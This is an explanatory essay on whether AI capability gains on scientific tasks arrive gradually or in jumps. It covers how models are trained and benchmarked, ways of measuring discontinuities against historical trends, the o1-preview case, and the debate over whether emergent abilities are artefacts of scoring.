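# Whether AI capability gains on scientific tasks arrive gradually or in jumps

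## How AI models are trained and tested on science

Large language models are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a request. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, these models could not reliably answer PhD-level science questions. Three years later, the leading models answered them as well as subject-matter experts, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts. They add that specific abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. Whether gains on scientific tasks come gradually or in jumps depends partly on how developers train models and partly on how testers score them.

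A single chemistry exercise can illustrate both training and testing. A substance decomposes by a first-order reaction with a half-life of 30 minutes. After how many minutes does a tenth of it remain: (A) 54, (B) 100, (C) 150 or (D) 300? In a first-order reaction, equal stretches of time remove equal fractions of whatever is left, so the share remaining after t minutes is (1/2)^(t/30). Setting this equal to 1/10 gives t = 30 × log₂(10), or about 100 minutes. The wrong options correspond to natural mistakes. For example, assuming that the substance disappears at a constant rate gives 54, and multiplying the half-life by ten gives 300.

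### Pre-training and the base model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight, and training adjusts these strengths. Models have billions of parameters. *ChemPro* (2026), a chemistry test graded from easy to difficult, groups the models it covers by size, from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion or more.

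Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage. The network processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. After the words "the half-life of a first-order reaction does not depend on the initial", a good model assigns a high probability to "concentration". Regularities that help with prediction, including those about chemical reactions, end up in the parameters without anyone programming them in.

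Training loss measures how badly the predictions go. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token),

so a token to which the model had given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it had given 0.01 adds 4.6. Lower is better. Researchers prefer to quote the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and they also call it log-perplexity. Microsoft, for instance, reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on a test set that belongs to OpenAI, a figure that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), passes on. With natural logarithms, this means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 44% on (geometric) average.

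Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The total grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They also estimate that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

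This training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the half-life exercise, it may well write "(B)", because its training text contained many solved exercises. It may also add a fifth option or start another exercise, since exam papers continue in those ways too.

### Reasoning models and agents

Further training teaches the base model to answer questions. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good replies and reward it for replies that people prefer. Since 2024 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. This method and more computation at answer time produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

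On the half-life exercise, a model without such training typically answers immediately with the letter its parameters make most probable after a single reading. A reasoning model might first write that an eighth of the substance remains after three half-lives and a sixteenth after four. It might then write that a tenth lies between the two, so the time must fall between 90 and 120 minutes, and only option (B) does. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so several easy predictions replace one hard one. This does not always work, and Bengio and colleagues note that reasoning systems also produce irrelevant or repetitive chains.

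A setting called reasoning effort often lets users and testers limit how much a model writes or computes before it answers. This setting can change a model's rank. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals one setting lower.

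An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, where it acts, receives the result and continues. Suppose the chemistry exercise provides a file of concentration readings from an instrument instead of a half-life. An agent can write a program to fit a curve to the readings, run it, use the error message to correct it, run it again and report the half-life. The same model without tools would have to do all the arithmetic in its written text.

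These stages arrived roughly in order. Larger pre-training runs drove most of the progress up to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The period of reasoning models began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI released the full o1 that December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents moved during 2025 from small demonstrations to some multi-step tasks, though with limited reliability. The strongest models at the end of November 2026 combine large pre-training runs, reasoning and tools. They include Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Google completed its Gemini 4 line on 18 November (all dates from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Users can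 no longer switch off reasoning in Fable 5.2.

How much each stage contributed is harder to establish than the dates. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that pre-training is the source of the intelligence and that most other techniques are ways to harness it. But the held-out losses published with the essay, which cover OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Pre-training has moved quickly again since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year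 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

These figures are only indirect evidence about chemistry, because OpenAI took the test text from its own program code. Mowshowitz adds that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted them. Small differences in loss may also correspond to large differences in ability. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that no one knows how low the loss can go, and he expects ever smaller improvements in loss to accompany larger leaps in ability as models approach that floor. He also grants that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering the loss. A record of training loss therefore omits much of the difference between a 2023 model and a 2025 one.

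### Four kinds of scientific task

A model can be excellent at one kind of scientific work and poor at another, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of task: recalling facts, solving a closed problem with a checkable answer, carrying out a defined piece of research, and running an open-ended project.

Recall needs only a stored fact, such as that the half-life of a first-order reaction stays the same as the substance runs out. The exercise about the remaining tenth is a closed problem, because it states everything the solver needs and a grader can check the answer against a key. A closed problem can still be unsolved. A mathematical conjecture, even one that has gone unproved for decades, is a closed problem as long as experts or a proof-checking program can verify a proof.

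In a defined piece of research, someone else has chosen the question and usually supplies the materials. A chemist might supply concentration readings at ten temperatures and ask whether the reaction is first-order throughout and how its rate depends on temperature. The work may take a skilled person hours or days. It allows several sound methods, and a grader has to rerun the analysis, compare it with an expert's, or mark it against a list of requirements.

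In an open-ended project, such as finding a catalyst that makes the decomposition useful in industry, the researcher has no answer key and must decide which substances to try, what to measure, how far to trust a surprising result and when to abandon a line of work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same difficulty in ordinary workplaces, where goals change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well.

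The boundaries between these kinds are not fixed. If a model's training text contained the half-life exercise word for word, along with its answer, the model may have recalled the answer instead of working it out, and an observer who sees only the letter "B" cannot tell which it did.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. The simplest score is the percentage of tasks a model gets right. GPQA, a widely used science benchmark, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts scored 65% on questions in their own field, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond,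 a harder subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not.

Other benchmarks ask for an answer without offering options. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses 105 problems from the textbook *Atkins' Physical Chemistry*, which involve the same sort of calculation as the half-life exercise. A model with almost no ability scores differently on the two formats, because random guessing gets about 25% on GPQA Diamond and close to zero on a benchmark where the model must produce a number.

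The harness is the software that runs the test. For the half-life exercise, it might place an instruction before the question ("finish with the letter of your answer"), send both to the model, search the reply for a letter, compare the letter with the key and record a one or a zero. If the model ends with "about 100 minutes" and no letter, a strict harness records a zero even though the chemistry is correct. In tests of agents, the harness also supplies the tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. A published score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness at a particular reasoning effort, and changing any of these can change the score.

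A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly every task, and it can then no longer separate a good model from a better one. On the easiest biochemistry questions in *ChemPro*, the best model in every size class scored 100%. Models of about 7 billion parameters already averaged 98%, so a tenfold increase in size could raise that average by only about two points.

A benchmark can also lose precision before models reach the maximum score. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate requires some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and METR estimated its limit at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that no one could then tell whether the apparent acceleration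 was real or a statistical artefact.

Scores can overstate ability when benchmark questions end up in training text, a problem known as data contamination. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose it. Benchmarks are also biased towards what is easy to grade. Using an answer key is cheaper than paying experts to judge answers, so most benchmarks consist of recall and closed problems, and success on them may not carry over to research. The October 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues gives results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic checks. The best models solved almost none of these problems at the beginning of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by the middle of 2025, while success rates on more realistic workplace tasks remained low.

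In science, too, some scores rose from near zero to near the maximum within about a year, while others hardly changed over the same model releases.

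## What counts as a jump

People who write about AI progress use "jump" for several different events: a new model beats the old record by an unusual margin, the pace of improvement permanently increases, or a task that no model could do becomes routine. Each of these can happen without the others, and each supports a different forecast.

### Level shifts, slope changes and threshold crossings

A level shift is a one-time rise above the earlier trend, after which progress continues at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. A threshold crossing is the point at which a task goes from almost never solved to usually solved. The invented series below illustrate all three. The last row gives the share of attempts in which the best model solves a single task, and the other rows give the best score on a benchmark.

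| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken trend | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| Level shift | 20 | 24 | 28 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| Slope change | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 44 | 52 |
| Threshold crossing | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 86% | 97% |

The level shift and the slope change end only two points apart, so someone who knew only the first and last scores could not tell which had happened. But five years after the end of the table, the series with the level shift would still be 10 points above the unbroken trend, while the one with the slope change would be 52 points above it. Both changes can also occur together, as in 20, 24, 28, 42, 50, 58. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allows for this in one of its statistical models by giving reasoning models a separate line with its own height and slope.

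Recognising a slope change takes time because only later scores can distinguish it from a small level shift or a lucky test run. At 18 months the score is 36 where the trend predicted 32, and any of the three could explain the difference.

A threshold crossing happens on one task, or a narrow group of similar tasks, and does not require a break in any trend. A model series that improves steadily will become able to solve a given problem at some release, and its results on that problem will then appear to jump.

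### How the axes change the verdict

The choice of vertical axis can create or remove a break. Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit every six months, and that its chance of answering a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. If every question on a benchmark has the same difficulty, the expected score goes 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% as ability rises from three units below that difficulty to three units above it. The six-month gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then falls back to 7, although ability rises at a constant rate.

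The size of a jump in task length similarly depends on the axis used. For example, the longest task a model can complete might take a person one hour, then two, then four, at half-yearly intervals, and then 16 hours for the next model half a year later. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling is an equal step, the trend predicted eight hours, so the new model is one doubling, or half a year, early. On an axis marked in hours, earlier progress averaged three hours a year. The 12-hour gain equals four years of progress at that rate but took half a year, so the model is three and a half years early.

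Whether a gain looks like a jump depends just as much on the horizontal axis. Suppose a score rises by five points with every tenfold increase in training computation, and one developer uses a hundred times as much as the previous record. The score jumps by ten points on a chart by date, but the new model falls on the existing trend line on a chart by computation. A better training method, which gets a higher score from the same computation, would put the model above the trend line on both charts. Comparing the charts helps show whether a gain came from more computation or a better method.

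Plotting performance against loss gives a third picture. If two base models have almost the same held-out loss, but further training makes the second far better at answering questions, the improvement appears as a nearly vertical line, even if it took years. Computation at answer time complicates all these charts. Reasoning models do better partly by thinking for longer, as Epoch AI points out, so a chart that omits this computation makes the whole gain look like the result of training.

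Which axis to use depends on the purpose. Someone planning for next year's models needs capability plotted against date, while a developer predicting what a larger training run will produce needs it plotted against training computation.

### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

Saying that a jump was large requires a unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, uses one that applies equally to ships, explosives and chess programs. AI Impacts studies how AI is likely to develop, and it wanted to know how often other technologies had leapt ahead of their trends. Its measure is

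jump in years = (new value − value the trend predicted) / earlier yearly rate.

In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. On the old trend it would now be at 610, so the invention is 190 units ahead, which at two units a year is a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the metric. If a metric stagnates for a century and then returns to its old trend line in a single step, the jump is zero, because only progress beyond the trend line counts.

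AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. A point far above a noisy trend may not be surprising, so AI Impacts also judges whether each jump is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends heavily on how researchers draw the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly have another shape. It uses the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period and requires at least two earlier points. It keeps the old rate after one surprising advance and recognises a new, faster period only after two in a row. The assumed shape can greatly change the size of a jump. The *Great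 Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But the naval record also fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend.

The group gathered about ninety suggested cases of abrupt change by asking online, offering a bounty and searching for steep graphs. It then looked for metrics with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century of progress in at least one metric, and another 53 produced smaller or less robust jumps. Because one event can affect several metrics, these 63 events produced 88 jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump.

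The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending short messages across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by 140 years' worth of progress. The rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year at about the same time, so this case combines a level shift with a slope change.

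The two AI trends in the collection were much smoother. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in earlier error rates, though only two years of contest data were available for comparison. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

The measure fails for many threshold crossings. If no model has ever solved a problem, the earlier rate of progress is zero, and dividing by it makes the first solution infinitely many years early. AI Impacts excludes these first appearances because every metric that starts at zero has one. A first proof of an open conjecture therefore needs a different test, such as how well models had been doing on slightly easier problems.

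### The o1-preview calculation

OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the period of reasoning models, is a natural candidate for a jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. It is a general index, so it can show whether o1-preview broke the overall trend but says little about science in particular. Epoch AI gives these values:

| Model | Release | ECI |
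|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.9 |

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the index rose 4.2 points in 1.27 years, or about 3.3 points a year. At that rate it would have gained another 0.8 points by September 2024 and reached 130.8. o1-preview scored 5.1 points higher than that, which put it a little over a year and a half ahead of the trend.

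If the trend is taken from Claude 3 Opus instead, it rises 3.1 points in less than four months, or about 10 points a year. It then predicts a value of 132.3 for September, which would make o1-preview about four months early.

AI Impacts' own rule favours the longer baseline, because a single fast step does not yet establish a new trend. But the longer baseline includes an unusual lull. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no later model has led the index for anywhere near as long as GPT-4 did. If the trend runs only from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, at 1.1 points a year, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 2.4 years early. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, made a bigger jump than the first reasoning model did. This mostly shows that a trend based on only two models is unreliable.

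The scores are also uncertain. OpenAI released the smaller o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, and a later edition of Epoch AI's table gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, that interval corresponds to a lead of eight months to 2.2 years on the slow baseline and three weeks to seven months on the fast one. The scores may change again because Epoch moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

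None of these figures comes close to ten years. To count even as a moderate jump on the slow baseline, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 164, on a scale that sets GPT-5, released eleven months later, at 150. A jump of a hundred years would have required more than 460. These thresholds are high partly because jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous pace, so a field that already moves quickly needs a larger gain to qualify. Language models took about three years to go from unreliable to expert-level answers on PhD-level science questions. A lead of a year and a half is half that time, so it could matter a great deal in practice and still be far too small for AI Impacts to count.

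### The argument that jumps are unlikely

The historical record supports a general argument against expecting jumps in AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets it out for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual work, but the reasoning applies to narrower abilities too. It has three premises:

1. Jumps of more than ten years are rare in metrics that people naturally care about.
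2. AI is a technology, so without special information its chance of a jump is the same as for other technologies.
3. The reasons people have offered for treating AI as an exception are unconvincing.

The conclusion is that a large jump in AI is improbable, although AI Impacts calls the matter an open question.

The first premise is weaker now than when the group wrote this. The group had verified only about five examples at the time, but it later found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of its 38 trends. It had picked all 38 because they looked abrupt, so the proportion is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. Large robust jumps were still rare, occurring about once per thousand years in an average trend, but they accounted for 14% of a trend's progress on average.

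Given these rates, choosing metrics after the fact can also mislead. For one benchmark named in advance, one jump per thousand years means a chance of about 1% over a decade. Someone who watches a hundred unrelated benchmarks over that decade should expect to find one jump, and can then present it as the important one. It is as easy to make the opposite mistake, because a sceptic can usually find some metric on which the same event looks smooth. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The words "naturally care about" in the first premise also leave room to dismiss awkward cases.

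The type of metric also matters. In AI Impacts' collection, trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Trends closer to a product's purpose averaged 0.3, though there were only six of them. If AI follows the same pattern, individual benchmarks should jump more often than a broad index like the ECI, and both should jump more often than the usefulness of AI to working scientists.

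Sudden investment could also make a jump more likely than the base rate suggests. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, was a huge, abrupt investment, and a similar project in AI could pull far ahead of the trend. AI Impacts gives a partial answer. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more valuable once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the cost would rise along with the benefit.

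The computation used in the largest AI training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a secret project with ten thousand times the computation of its rivals would be a little under six years ahead of the trend. A ten-year lead would take nearly ten million times its rivals' computation. Sudden spending could produce a level shift that mattered, but probably not one large enough for AI Impacts to count, unless the money also bought a new technique.

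The objection about a missing insight predicts a new technique. If intelligence depends on one fairly simple algorithm, researchers might find it in a single step and gain most of its benefits at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things before, and jumps were still rare. It would change its mind if it had both strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. This reply relies on the base rate it is defending, so it will not persuade anyone who already thinks that intelligence is a special case.

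People who expect jumps often point to human evolution. Humans separated from other apes recently in evolutionary terms, and only humans do science. AI Impacts answers that evolution did not select for scientific ability, whereas AI developers work directly on the abilities they want and so should pass through the intermediate stages.

### Whether weaker versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the best-known argument for continuity. He argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful system before the system itself, because the worse version is easier to work out. He adds that this version would already have effects almost as large. To make the claim testable, he predicts that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

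Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be very fast. Continuity rules out a large level shift with nothing leading up to it, but the rate of progress can increase repeatedly. Christiano expects weaker systems to transform the world before the strongest ones arrive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of this view, accepts that precursors nearly always exist. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, he argued that nearly the same technology need not have nearly the same effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, he wrote, "but they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". He also cited DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other methods of finding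 those shapes. This is a threshold crossing in usefulness, which can happen even if accuracy improves smoothly. Christiano's position holds only if such thresholds are uncommon, or spread out enough across different tasks that their combined effect is gradual.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, considers "discontinuity" a misleading name for what he expects. He thinks improvement will come mainly from "new systems coming online on qualitatively steeper improvement curves", rather than from existing systems progressing along their current curves. Even if each curve were smooth, progress would speed up sharply whenever a system on a steeper curve overtook the best existing one.

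The first reasoning models fit parts of both accounts. OpenAI released a weaker version, o1-preview, three months before the full o1, which scored almost seven points higher on the ECI. But the new type of model has also improved faster. According to Epoch AI, the top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

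## How smooth improvement can look sudden in test scores

The argument over jumps in language models began with base models, two years before the first reasoning model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and large ones scored clearly above it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their charts plot performance against training computation or model size rather than time.

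One of their curves covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several tenfold increases in training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose at about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

A second curve comes from Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Neither the largest GPT-3 model nor Chinchilla, a later model trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without the design change they had suggested. A forecaster who extended the GPT-3 curve would have predicted continued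 failure.

Not all of these cases are full threshold crossings. On a test of truthfulness, for example, the largest model in DeepMind's Gopher family rose to a little over 20 points above chance, still far from solving the task most of the time.

### The objection that scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), proposed that many of these rises come from the scoring rule. For example, the correct answer to 4,718 + 3,596 is 8,314. A model that answers 8,214 has three of the four digits right, but exact-match scoring gives it zero, the same as a model that answers with a random word. If larger models get steadily more digits right, exact-match scoring hides the improvement until they start getting whole answers right.

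"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make smooth improvement look sudden, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, showed steady improvement instead.

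Small test sets make the effect worse. If a model gets each digit right 30% of the time, and the digits are independent, it gets a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, every model in the family scored above chance, even when graded by exact match.

For models they could not query, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The second gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and nothing otherwise. When they re-scored several of LaMDA's emergent tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities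 are from the right answer, the sharp rises disappeared. They also deliberately made small image networks that improved smoothly appear to leap, by counting only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

They also warn that selection can produce apparent jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which makes tens of thousands of possible curves, and some would look like jumps by chance.

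The paper claims less than its title suggests. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer blames the mirage entirely on "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper itself concludes only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved among small models even while scores stayed near chance. But they considered harsh scoring an incomplete explanation, because many emergent tasks only require choosing an option, not producing a long answer. Multiple-choice grades can still change abruptly. If the correct option's probability rises from 30% to 40% while a wrong option stays at 35%, the grade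 on that question goes from zero to one. A whole benchmark's score changes suddenly only if many of its questions go from wrong to right at about the same scale.

### A derivation with ten steps

Scientific problems often require a chain of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the result. If a derivation has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole derivation right with probability p¹⁰. That is 11% at p = 0.80, 35% at 0.90, 60% at 0.95 and 90% at 0.99. If the test gave credit for each correct step, the average scores would be 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. Small improvements on individual steps can therefore look like a jump when a test counts only complete derivations.

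By the same calculation, a model can complete a chain of ln 0.5 / ln p steps half the time. That is about 3 steps at p = 0.80, 7 at 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that this length grows sharply once accuracy on single steps passes about 80%. The length of task a model completes can therefore grow rapidly even when gains on short questions seem to be slowing.

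Actual models depart from this formula in several ways. They do not keep the same accuracy throughout a long task, as the same paper found, and they sometimes correct themselves. A simple extension shows how much correction matters. Let r be the share of wrong steps that the model notices. It redoes each of those steps, as many times as necessary, with the same chance of success each time, and it never rejects a correct step. The chance that a step ends up correct is then

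q = p / (1 − r(1 − p)),

and the chance of completing all ten is q¹⁰.

| Accuracy on one attempt at a step | No errors noticed | Half noticed | Nine in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 6% | 52% |
| 80% | 11% | 31% | 78% |
| 90% | 35% | 58% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Good error correction makes the rise down a column gentler. A model that catches nine errors in ten already completes about half of the derivations at 60% accuracy per step. Learning to correct errors can also cause a jump across a row. At 80% accuracy per step, a model that learns to catch nine errors in ten goes from completing 11% of the derivations to completing 78%, even though its first attempts are no better. A researcher who tracked only first-attempt accuracy would see no reason for the rise.

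Repeated attempts help much less when the errors are systematic. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, found that if a model is consistently wrong on even one step, success becomes practically impossible, and taking a majority vote among several attempts does not help. For example, a model might be 99% reliable on nine steps of a derivation but 5% reliable on the tenth because it misunderstands a sign convention. It completes about 5% of the derivations. Its average accuracy per step is almost 90%, and it would complete 33% if the errors were spread evenly across the steps. Once it learns the convention and is 99% reliable on the tenth step too, it completes about 90%. The sharp rise comes from learning a single missing skill. Partial credit would show an improvement of only nine points, making the change look smaller than it was.

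### Benchmarks with equal or mixed difficulty

The spread of difficulty across a benchmark also affects how sudden progress looks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, provides a way to calculate the effect. An item response model uses a table of who answered what correctly to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes the two main versions. The simpler, one-parameter version is the formula used earlier for a benchmark whose questions were all equally hard. The two-parameter version adds a second number for each question, called discrimination, and the chance of a correct answer becomes

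P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets the steepness of the curve. At a high value, a small gain in ability turns a probable failure into a probable success.

The next table shows expected scores on three invented benchmarks as ability rises in equal steps, with a = 2 for every question. On the first benchmark, every question has difficulty 0. On the second, difficulties are spread evenly from −6 to 6. On the third, half the questions have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3.

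| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Mixed difficulty | 25% | 33% | 42% | 50% | 58% | 67% | 75% |
| Two clusters | 25% | 44% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 56% | 75% |

The model improves at the same rate in all three rows. On the first benchmark, its score follows the same pattern as in the earlier example but rises more steeply, with most of the gain in two steps. On the second, it gains about eight points at each step. On the third, it seems to stall halfway and then jump. A Wright map, which places the questions and the models on one scale, would show the gap. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends using one to check whether a benchmark covers the full range of ability.

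Multiple-choice questions also hide early progress. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) adds a guessing floor to the formula, equal to one divided by the number of options. With four options, the first three scores in the equal-difficulty row become 25.2%, 26.3% and 33.9%. On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, chance moves a score near 25% by about three points in either direction. The first gain, of 1.1 points, would be too small to detect, so the model would seem to start learning late.

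A smooth ability estimate does not prove that the underlying ability improves smoothly, however. The formula assumes a particular shape of curve, which sets the units of the ability scale. If the upper part of the scale were stretched and the curve changed to match, the formula would fit the same answers equally well, but steady progress would look like acceleration. The formula also assumes a single ability, although checking a proof and writing one may require different skills.

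The ECI has the same limitation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind it, fits a related statistical model to average benchmark scores because results for single questions are often unavailable. *Messier* (2026) fitted the one-parameter formula to individual agent tasks and ranked models in nearly the same order as the ECI. This supports the ECI's ordering, but it doesn't show whether the distances between models are right, and those distances are needed to judge whether progress has jumped.

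### Sharp rises that survive smoother scoring

Replies to Schaeffer and colleagues changed both how models were scored and what the scores were plotted against. Model size had become a poor guide to performance by then, because a well-trained small model could beat a large one. Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted performance against pre-training loss. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

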